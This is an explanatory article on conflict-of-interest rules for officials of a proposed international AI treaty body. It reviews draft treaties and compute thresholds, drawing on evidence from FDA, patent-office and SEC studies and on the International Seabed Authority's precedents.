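# Conflict-of-interest rules for officials of an international AI treaty body

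## What an AI treaty body would decide, and why its officials' ties matter

Conflict-of-interest rules restrict the private interests of people who make public decisions. A judge does not hear a case about a company she part-owns, and a drug regulator usually has to sell any shares in drug firms before taking the job. An international organisation with power over AI would need similar rules. Its decisions could enrich or ruin some very valuable companies, and many of the people who understand the technology have worked for those companies or hope to.

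The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work for chemical plants. A treaty that prohibited some AI models would need a similar body to apply it, probably with a council of states, a director-general, staff, inspectors and outside experts. An official is anyone who takes, prepares or advises on the treaty body's decisions, though officials' legal status varies. A developer is any company, state agency or other organisation that trains AI models, and a prohibited model is one whose training, possession or use the treaty forbids. A tie is anything that connects an official to a developer, such as shares, a job, an advisory role, a relative or a political affiliation.

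### Where negotiations stood in December 2026

No treaty banning any class of AI models was in force in December 2026. The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* describes as a product of ambition and compromise. The Convention gives states duties covering AI systems throughout their life cycle, but it bans no models, gives states wide latitude in how they treat private companies, and does not require them to apply it to national security work.

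Calls for something stronger multiplied in September 2026. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argued that warnings from the heads of technology companies required urgent international legal work. World leaders at the United Nations then called for pacing and coordination, which Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed while asking for practical solutions. In Washington, lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This national bill has not become law. Talks on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons went badly, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for taking the matter to another forum in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*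 (2026).

Anyone designing ethics rules for an AI treaty body therefore has to work from drafts.

### The published drafts

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed limits on AI models based on the computation used to train them, which is a rough proxy for how capable they will be. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. States would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴.

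The draft leaves open who would run this. Article VI commits states only to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would verify compliance, study how to control powerful systems and adjust both thresholds. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Under that wording, the agency might itself become a developer, with a stake in whether the moratorium is lifted. Three years later, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, was still urging governments to prohibit superintelligence.

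The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every member state a seat in the agency's Conference of the Parties, which sets policy and the budget. Below the Conference is an Executive Council with fifteen seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the Conference fills the other ten by region for two-year terms. The council approves inspections by majority vote, rules on violations and appoints a director-general for four years, renewable once. The director-general heads a Technical Secretariat, whose divisions track chips,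 review planned training runs and police the boundary of restricted research.

The ISIA draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, states must report to the ISIA beforehand and hand over the training code, and the agency may monitor or pause the work. If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the run may go ahead unless the agency has given notice that it needs longer. Staff could therefore favour a developer unobtrusively by letting the deadline pass.

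The secretariat normally submits changes to the thresholds to the council. But if inaction poses a security risk, the director-general alone may immediately change the thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, and the limits on research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a different design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It puts the United States and China in charge because the team thinks an agreement adapts faster when fewer parties have to consent to changes. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the ISIA. Every training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, so either inspector can hold up a run. When the proposal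 appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

| Decision | ISIA draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the director-general | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Emergency change to a threshold | Director-general alone for 30 days, then a majority of council members present and voting | Director-general alone for 30 days, then council approval, with a veto for each member |
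| Ordering a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Exempting a large training run | Two-thirds of the council, for activities the director-general deems safe | Technical body, with a veto for each council member |
| Making a violation finding | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |

Under the consensus rule, a finding against the United States or China would apparently need that country's own vote. Another proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would give a network of AI safety institutes the power to pause development, so many of the officials might be national civil servants.

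None of the three draft treaties appears to contain a conflict-of-interest clause. Miotti's draft refers to investigation by "independent evaluators" but does not define independence. The nearest rule, in the ISIA draft, covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the team's members, so either can reject an inspector it distrusts. But inspectors do not have to tell either state about shares or past employers, and the rule does not cover council delegates or the director-general. The annotations also quote a passage in the IAEA's statute that forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. The same paragraph forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency, but the ISIA draft has no equivalent of that ban.

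In the US–China draft, the articles that set up the council and technical body and set the rules on training and chips contain no conflict-of-interest clause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers all fifteen articles, doesn't mention one either. As of December 2026, no other published draft was known to bar officials from having ties to developers of prohibited models.

Both MIRI drafts specify who votes and by what majority, but not whether those voters may own part of the company concerned. It would be unfair to read much into this gap. The ISIA draft includes a warning that its drafters are not well versed in international law, and it leaves most detail to annexes that nobody has written in full. International organisations also tend to put staff conduct rules in internal regulations.

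### Who gains and who loses from three decisions

Changing a threshold is probably the most valuable of the treaty body's routine decisions, and the easiest to pass off as a technicality. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit. Raising the limit fivefold would let developers train new models of that size, which the proposed limit would prohibit.

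Officials would have to revisit the limit repeatedly, with money at stake each time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Unless the treaty's restrictions on research slowed that trend, a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall to a ninth of its original value within two years.

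An official's ties could push them towards either a looser or a stricter limit on training. A developer planning a bigger model gains from a higher limit, and so do the firms that would sell it chips. But a developer whose large models predate the treaty could keep using them, and a strict limit on new training would protect it from challengers, so an official with shares in that company might profit from tightening the limit. A watchdog that looked only for leniency would miss this. Governments are split in a similar way. A state whose developers are ahead may like a freeze, which a state whose developers are behind may see as a permanent disadvantage.

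The director-general's emergency power concentrates these interests in one person. It applies only when inaction would create a security risk, which suggests it is meant for tightening the limit, but the wording does not rule out a temporary increase. In a thirty-day increase, about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model would still exist after the increase expired. An official can also profit without influencing any decision, for example by selling chip shares on Monday knowing that the limit will fall on Tuesday.

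Ordering an inspection moves less money but offers more chances for quiet interference. Under the ISIA draft, the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The developer loses time and risks exposing trade secrets. Rivals gain from the interruption and from anything that leaks. The state that requested the inspection sees inside a competitor's facility and gains a diplomatic advantage if the inspectors find something. Outside specialists may get paid work from the inspection.

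An official who wanted to shield a developer could argue that the evidence was not credible, or warn the site before the 24 hours began. Less obviously, the official could use up inspections on innocent sites in the same country, since the draft allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the council changes the number.

Finding a violation is the treaty body's most consequential decision. The ISIA draft directs its penalties at states, but whether a state has broken the treaty will often depend on what a developer in its territory trained. Once the council finds a violation, it may demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. Surrendering a cluster of 10,000 H100s would mean losing roughly $310 million of hardware, based on the draft's 2025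 price of around $500,000 for sixteen. The developer's investors and employees would also lose, the host government would lose standing and capacity, and competitors could pick up the developer's customers and staff. A finding of no violation spares the developer these losses, so it has a strong reason to want friends among the people preparing the file.

Such friends may be hard to avoid, because the pool of experts is small. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. On the harder task of developing a frontier model, the annotations to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of computing power. A treaty body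 that refused everyone who had worked at a developer would struggle to understand what it was inspecting, but if it hired them freely, it would send inspectors to visit their former colleagues. The evidence on how far such ties change decisions comes mostly from other fields.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual starting point is the definition in the 2003 guidelines for public services from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. A public official has a conflict of interest when their private interests *could* improperly influence how they perform their public duties. Even an entirely honest official who has taken no bribe and made no bad decision can therefore have one.

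The guidelines distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. Suppose an analyst in the secretariat owns shares in a developer. The conflict is actual if her unit asks her to advise on a threshold that the developer wants to raise. It is only potential if she works in payroll and handles nothing that affects the developer, but it would become actual as soon as she transferred to the threshold unit. If she sold the shares a year ago but an old filing still lists her as an owner, the conflict is apparent, because outsiders may reasonably believe she has a stake in the outcome when she has none.

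An apparent conflict of interest that would often be harmless in a national ministry could do damage in an AI treaty body, because its member governments would suspect one another of cheating. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed agreement because the parties do not trust each other. A state that had just lost a ruling would have good reason to publicise the analyst's old filing, and the treaty body would then have to defend both the ruling and the analyst.

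The OECD's definition also fits political ties badly, because it was written with national civil servants in mind and depends on *private* interests. A council delegate with no private interest in the result may still vote as instructed by a government that owns or favours a developer. A treaty body therefore needs a wider definition, in which a conflict of interest is any tie, including a political one, that could improperly influence an official's duties.

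Conflict-of-interest rules use four standard remedies. A ban forbids officials to have a certain tie. Divestiture requires them to sell or give up a financial interest, normally by a deadline. Recusal lets an official keep the tie and the post but take no part in decisions that the tie affects. Disclosure requires the official to report the tie to the organisation or the public, and leaves others to decide what to do about it.

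How well a conflict-of-interest rule works depends on the official's post. If an analyst recuses herself, a colleague can take over the file, but a council member's absence may change the result of a vote. The ISIA draft gives the emergency power over thresholds to the director-general personally and names no deputy, so if the director-general stepped aside because of a shareholding, nobody could use that power.

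## Evidence on whether ties change decisions

Most research on this question examines three American agencies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, the Patent and Trademark Office, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Their work leaves public records, such as committee transcripts, patent files and court dockets, so researchers can compare a named person's decisions with that person's shares, consulting fees or next job. The results conflict, partly because the agencies differ and the researchers measured different things.

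### Votes on drug advisory committees

Before deciding on a drug, the FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside scientists to vote on whether the drug is safe and effective. Many of these scientists consult for drug companies or own shares in them.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the transcripts of 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a tie at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only about 1 per cent of members' appearances ended in recusal. For the 76 meetings that included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, they recounted the votes without anyone who had a tie to the drug's maker or to a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4, but no recount changed the outcome.

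In individual votes, members with ties to a competitor were, unexpectedly, 20 per cent more likely than untied colleagues to vote for the drug, while members with ties to its maker showed no clear difference. The comparison involving the maker had only 11 usable meetings, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Lurie and colleagues also suggest that the FDA may have screened out people with the biggest ties to the maker, or that a tie to any drug company may signal sympathy for the whole industry.

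Ties can still decide a close vote. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 committee meeting on three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, held just after their study period. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without such ties. If the members with ties had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

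Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members who had ties only to the company whose drug was under review, known as the sponsor, from members who also had ties to its competitors. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor had odds of voting for it 1.49 times as high as members with no ties. If members with no ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor, those with a financial interest only in the sponsor would have a 60 per cent chance. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which on the same assumption gives a chance of about 83 per cent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

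*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) cites two earlier studies, one of which the FDA commissioned in 2009, that found no significant link between members' financial ties and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 2019) reports a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant negative link under a broader one. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their ties did. When Congress in effect excluded members with ties, average expertise fell sharply and committees voted for approval more often. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes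 mixed.

On balance, members with an exclusive tie to one company probably vote more favorably to it, especially if they sit on its advisory board. The number of members with ties is much less informative about voting.

All these studies also leave out rewards that arrive after the vote. *Science* magazine investigated company payments to doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. It found widespread later payments and research support. The FDA's safeguards were not designed to prevent these.

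### Patent examiners and their future employers

Research on patents has measured the effect of future rewards more directly. A patent examiner decides largely alone whether an invention deserves a patent, since busy supervisors approve most decisions as a formality. Many examiners later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firm that eventually hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The office granted 63 per cent of applications overall. The lower end of each range accounts for examiners who are lenient with all firms and firms that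 do well with all examiners.

Examiners were also more lenient towards firms that might have hired them. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for other firms in the same postal district as the examiner's eventual employer. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, because later patents cited those granted to future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires a secret agreement, since an examiner need only avoid annoying people who may soon consider her for a job.

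### Securities lawyers who became tougher

At the SEC, the prospect of a private job seems to have had nearly the opposite effect. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also went to criminal prosecutors, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

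About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms. In cases with damages, they had won larger amounts than the other lawyers, but they were no tougher on other measures. The clearest result was for lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28 per cent higher damages than those who joined a firm with a middling amount of it. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

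deHaan and colleagues explain this as investment in human capital: a lawyer who builds hard cases shows future employers what she can do. They contrast it with rent seeking, in which an official goes easy on an industry to win its favour. They found some of that too. Enforcement was weaker on a few measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni. In both situations, contacts may be worth more to an employer than skill.

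The study covers only cases that the SEC actually filed, and a lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour could more safely drop an investigation before that point. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to check this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would be hard to drop, and found no difference. That helps a little, but the problem would be in cases with little press coverage.

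In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive. Evidence on more senior officials leans towards tougher enforcement by those with industry ties. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang followed about 500 heads of federal agencies that issue fines and found that those who moved between government and industry enforced rules more strictly.

### Why both results can hold

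The SEC study compares lawyers with one another, whereas the patent study compares how the same examiner treats different firms. An official can be stricter than her colleagues in general and still be lenient with the one firm she hopes to join. Some patent examiners may have behaved this way. Patents from examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents, which suggests better judgement overall. The quality of their patents fell only when the applicant was a future or likely employer.

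The effect of ties also depends on who loses from a tough decision. A patent examiner who rejects an application harms the firm that might hire her, whereas an SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages usually harms some other firm's client, so her future employer sees her skill without being harmed.

The third difference is what employers want. Officials have reason to be strict if future employers pay for expertise, but friendly if those employers pay for access. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that the merits of revolving-door moves can vary by agency. Across American companies, government experience seems to count most in jobs that consist of talking to officials. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, estimate that nearly 70 per cent of corporate lobbyists have worked in government, compared with under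 2 per cent of the much larger policy teams that do research and planning.

An AI treaty body looks more like the patent office on the first two points. A small group of developers would be both the parties to its cases and the most likely future employers of its staff. An inspector might want to build a reputation for rigour, but employers probably could not see much of her work because it would be confidential.

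### Whether companies choose friends or make them

A tie can be correlated with a favourable decision without having caused it. A drug company that needs a consultant will naturally look for a scientist who already thinks well of its drug. For example, Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable public testimony at FDA meetings. But companies choose which speakers to support, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting.

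Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that people with industry ties may also know the subject best. Some of their votes for a drug may simply be correct.

Contact can also shape officials' opinions. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog cites an argument that the careers of SEC division heads may expose the agency to cultural biases, which could happen even if no one wanted money or a job. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues looked for a similar effect among ordinary SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and found no systematic difference in how their cases ended.

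Tabakovic and Wollmann come closest to showing that the prospect of a job changes patent examiners' decisions. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit almost at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from a favoured firm. Leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private hiring and 7.4 in weak years. If examiners had merely liked those firms' work, their leniency should not have varied with the job market. Examiners also tend to take jobs near where they studied. Those who later left the office granted more patents to firms near their old universities, whereas those who stayed showed no such pattern. Examiners chose their universities before seeing any of the applications, so the quality of nearby firms' applications cannot explain that choice.

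No FDA study has a design this strong. Even the change in the law that excluded members with ties altered the committees' expertise at the same time, so the effect of the ties alone is unclear.

Which remedy will work depends on the source of the bias. If shares or the hope of a job cause it, divestiture or a ban on taking the job should reduce it. If developers instead pick people who already agree with them, those people will hold the same opinions after selling their shares or resigning from an advisory board. Recusing them or appointing someone else would deal with that problem.

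### Officials' shares and moves into AI companies

Most of the recent work counts officials' ties, which shows how common the opportunity for bias is but not how often ties change decisions. The Wall Street Journal examined about 31,000 financial disclosure forms from 2016 to 2021. More than 2,600 senior US officials, over one in five of those in the executive branch, had reported owning stock in companies that lobbied their own agency, according to Truthout's *Thousands of Federal Officials Have Owned Stock in Companies They Govern*. In March 2026 ProPublica released the finances of more than 1,500 Trump appointees, as IBTimes UK reported.

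Even the direction of any effect is uncertain. In *Outer Limits of Bureaucratic Neutrality*, Peterson (2016) made two opposite predictions about members of the US labour relations board who own shares. They might create precedents that shield every employer in the sector, or they might support closer scrutiny of the competitors of firms they part-own. Shares in an AI developer could likewise lead an official to shield the whole industry or to support closer scrutiny of that developer's competitors.

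The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (August 2026) identified more than 100 former senior officials of the Biden administration who had joined the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce Department office in charge of expanding American chip manufacturing. The project campaigns against such moves. Its count covers one administration and defines the AI industry broadly enough to include defence contractors and investment firms. The count is not evidence that any of these people favoured a future employer while in office.

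*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a much larger study, traces the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. The study attributes this to the recruits' knowledge. But the government also renegotiated the simpler contracts more often, at extra cost to itself, which is harder to explain by knowledge alone. No one appears to have matched AI officials' decisions to their later employers yet, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents.

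### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is usually the cheapest remedy, and in theory it works because people who know about a tie will discount what the official tells them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the details.

The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some acted as estimators, who earned more for accurately guessing how much money was in each of six jars. The jars held $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received written advice from an adviser who had examined it closely. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these a bold note under the advice disclosed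 this incentive.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their figures by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure, but this difference was not statistically significant and was too small to offset the exaggeration. They ended up less accurate than estimators who had not been told about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may also feel entitled to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

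One flaw in the design was that students generally underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes accidentally closer to the truth. Cain reports a follow-up in which 261 people worked on a more familiar problem, the sale prices of four local houses. The same adviser and estimator worked together for four rounds, and advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. Advice was still higher when the conflict was disclosed, averaging $255,394 compared with $236,137 without disclosure, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, yet disclosure affected the two sides' earnings in much the same way as before.

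Later experiments both support and limit the finding. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied strategic exaggeration and moral licence further and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Other experimenters have found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

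The experiments are a poor model of an ethics office, because an office that receives an official's declaration can reassign the work, while the estimators could only decide how much of the advice to believe. They are a better model of the FDA meetings that Lurie and colleagues describe, where a committee secretary reads out members' ties and most of those members then vote. A treaty body that followed the FDA's practice might make its analysts more willing to slant their advice without making its council more skeptical of it.

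People can also disclose selectively. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* covers stock trades by members of the US Congress from 2013 to 2023. Around elections, members disproportionately disclosed their less profitable trades, and some illegally delayed required disclosures until after the election.

### How far the findings carry over

The patent results are most relevant to officials who decide alone, such as a director-general using the emergency power over thresholds or an inspector who can delay a training run. Like patent examiners, these officials would have wide discretion, and outsiders would struggle to tell a favour from an honest judgement.

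In a simple model, one member's tie changes a fifteen-seat council's decision less than it changes her own vote. The model assumes that members vote independently and that each, without a tie, is equally likely to vote either way. If a tie raises one member's chance of voting for a developer from 50 to 60 per cent, as in Pham-Kanter's main result, the developer's chance of winning a majority rises by about two percentage points. If the tie is as strong as an exclusive advisory-board seat, that chance rises by about seven points. Real delegates would often vote in blocs on their governments' instructions, which could make one vote irrelevant or decisive. None of the studies measures that kind of political tie.

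Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about members with several ties may not apply to decisions on thresholds. A vote on a drug often helps one company and hurts its competitors, so ties to both sides may cancel out. A higher training limit could help several developers at once, so an official with shares in all of them would have more reason to support it. deHaan and colleagues did not study rule-making, so their findings also provide little reassurance about threshold decisions.

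The problem is probably worse for an AI treaty body, because the leading developers are rich and few. Patent examiners with a couple of years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney could start on up to $160,000. Leading AI developers could offer much larger rises. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that at least half of the leniency towards a future employer extended to other firms nearby. If treaty body officials behaved similarly, almost every developer they judged would benefit. But nobody has measured how bias grows with the size of the reward, so any estimate for AI would be a guess.

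A treaty body could not wait for its own data on whether ties change decisions, because it might make only a handful of violation findings in a decade. Lurie and colleagues had just 11 usable cases for one of their main comparisons from four years of FDA meetings. The body would have to choose its rules using evidence from elsewhere, and it might never learn whether they worked.

Strict rules are also likely to exclude more expertise from a treaty body than from the FDA's drug committees. Lurie and colleagues noted that in 7 of the 16 drug committees, ties were present in 20 per cent or less of appearances, and took this as a sign that largely independent committees are feasible. But the FDA can recruit from a large academic profession, whereas a treaty body would have few frontier AI experts to choose from even before it excluded everyone with a past or present tie.

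## Which officials are covered, and where the rules are written

The most useful precedent for an AI treaty body is probably the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A small number of companies and states want the Authority's permission to mine there, much of what they submit is secret, and few experts understand the work. Negotiators wrote a ban on financial ties into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea itself, and the Authority has operated under the ban for three decades.

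### The ban in the Law of the Sea Convention

The ban is in two sentences of the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*. Article 168 forbids the secretary-general and staff from having any financial interest in activities relating to exploration and exploitation in the Area. Article 163 applies the same ban to members of two expert commissions. The more important one, the Legal and Technical Commission, reviews mining applications and drafts environmental rules. Neither article sets a minimum amount, so owning even one share could breach the ban. Both articles cover all mining in the Area, whether or not the company has broken any rules.

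The wording doesn't mention state delegates or officials' relatives. An official could apparently own shares in a nickel mine on land, even though seabed mining might put that mine out of business. The articles also don't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a salary counts.

Only the duty of secrecy continues after officials leave. They may never disclose industrial secrets, proprietary data or other confidential information they learned in the job, but neither article stops them from joining a mining company immediately.

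Article 168 also lets states, and the people or companies they sponsor to mine, complain if a staff member's breach harms them. The Authority must then bring a case against the staff member before a tribunal, and the complainant may take part. If the tribunal recommends dismissal, the secretary-general must dismiss the staff member.

This procedure is narrower than the ban. It applies to "a staff member", which apparently excludes the secretary-general, and Article 163 has no equivalent for commission members. A state that suspects a breach but has not suffered from it cannot start a case. The Convention also left the choice of tribunal to later rules. In February 2000, more than five years after the Authority was created, a note to the draft staff regulations of the International Seabed Authority (2000) said that neither the UN's staff tribunal nor the Convention's seabed court seemed to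 have jurisdiction. The draft proposed a special three-person tribunal appointed by the UN Secretary-General.

### From delegates to dependants

Governments appoint the council delegates who would vote on inspections and violation findings, and can replace them at will. A delegate's job is to argue and vote for her government, so she could not do it under a rule requiring her to ignore her government's wishes. The Law of the Sea Convention therefore bars only the secretary-general and staff of the International Seabed Authority from taking instructions. It even reserves four of the 36 seats on the Authority's Council for states with some of the largest investments in seabed mining.

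But a government's instructions do not cover personal profit. If a delegate openly defends her country's developer, other states know whose interest she serves and can bargain accordingly. If she also owns shares in it, even her own government cannot tell whether her advice serves the country or her finances. Governments therefore have their own reasons to accept a ban on private gain. According to *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a 2026 study by Hannah Lily and Robert Forster for the anti-corruption research centre U4, nearly all of them have already accepted the principle. All but two of the Authority's members have signed up to the UN Convention against Corruption, which requires states to have systems for preventing conflicts of interest.

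In 2022 the Seabed Authority had no such ban, and the president of its Council also headed an organisation that held one of the Authority's exploration contracts. U4 reports that nobody questioned this in the Authority's proceedings.

For delegates, the realistic remedy is a treaty ban on owning part of a developer or taking pay from one, combined with a duty on the state to send a substitute. The vote belongs to the state, so the state keeps it when it replaces a delegate. If a ministry trained its own models, the state would have to send someone from another ministry. Recusing the state itself is much harder. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea excluded the state sponsoring a mining application from the consensus needed to reject it, but a 1994 agreement replaced that procedure with a vote that has no such exclusion.

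The director-general needs the strictest rules. Under the ISIA draft, the council appoints the director-general and could also recall them. The Seabed Authority's Assembly, in which every member state sits, elects its secretary-general for four years. The secretary-general personally negotiates contracts with mining companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022). Recusal would work badly for a director-general who alone holds an emergency power, so they must divest before taking office. Someone else must also decide the director-general's own requests for permission. Under the Seabed Authority's draft regulations of 2000, staff ask the secretary-general for permission before taking an outside job or a gift from a company, but the secretary-general has no superior to ask. In an AI treaty body, the council could decide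 such requests on the advice of an outside ethics officer.

The director-general appoints the permanent staff, who would review training runs, draft threshold proposals and prepare the files for violation findings. A full ban is realistic for them because they are employees whom the treaty body can dismiss. The International Seabed Authority's staff regulations require each recruit to sign a declaration promising to have no financial interest in mining in the Area (International Seabed Authority, 2023). Recusal can deal with ties that a staff member cannot give up, such as a sister who works for a developer, but it requires a second person who understands the file. The Authority's secretariat had only 57 established posts (International Seabed Authority, 2026), and an AI treaty body might be just as thinly staffed in some specialities.

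Inspectors can warn a site of a visit, overlook a server room or write an ambiguous report. The treaty should mention inspectors explicitly, because a ban that covered only "the staff" might miss them if the body hired them on separate terms. The Law of the Sea Convention refers to a "staff of inspectors" under the direction of the International Seabed Authority's Council, but U4 found that plans for such a staff were still under discussion. The Authority's draft *General Policy on whistleblowing* (2026) lists inspectors separately from secretariat staff. Inspectors also need a conflict-of-interest check before each visit, since an inspector with no connection to one site may have helped to build the next.

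Governments choose the staff they lend, and the director-general accepts them. These staff may do the same work as permanent staff, but their promotion depends on an employer at home. The Seabed Authority's draft regulations gave them the same letter of appointment and the same duties as everyone else, and prohibited reserving any post for a particular state. An AI treaty body should do the same, and should refuse anyone whose home employer is a developer, because that person has a job waiting there. For other lent staff, it can apply the ordinary ban and keep them off cases involving the agency that lent them.

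Outside experts often have more power than their advisory role suggests. At the International Seabed Authority, states nominate the members of the Legal and Technical Commission, and the Council elects them for five years. The commission had 41 members in March 2026, according to the Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes first part of 31st session* (2026). When the commission recommends a mining contract, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of several groups of states, and as of 2022 the Council had never done so.

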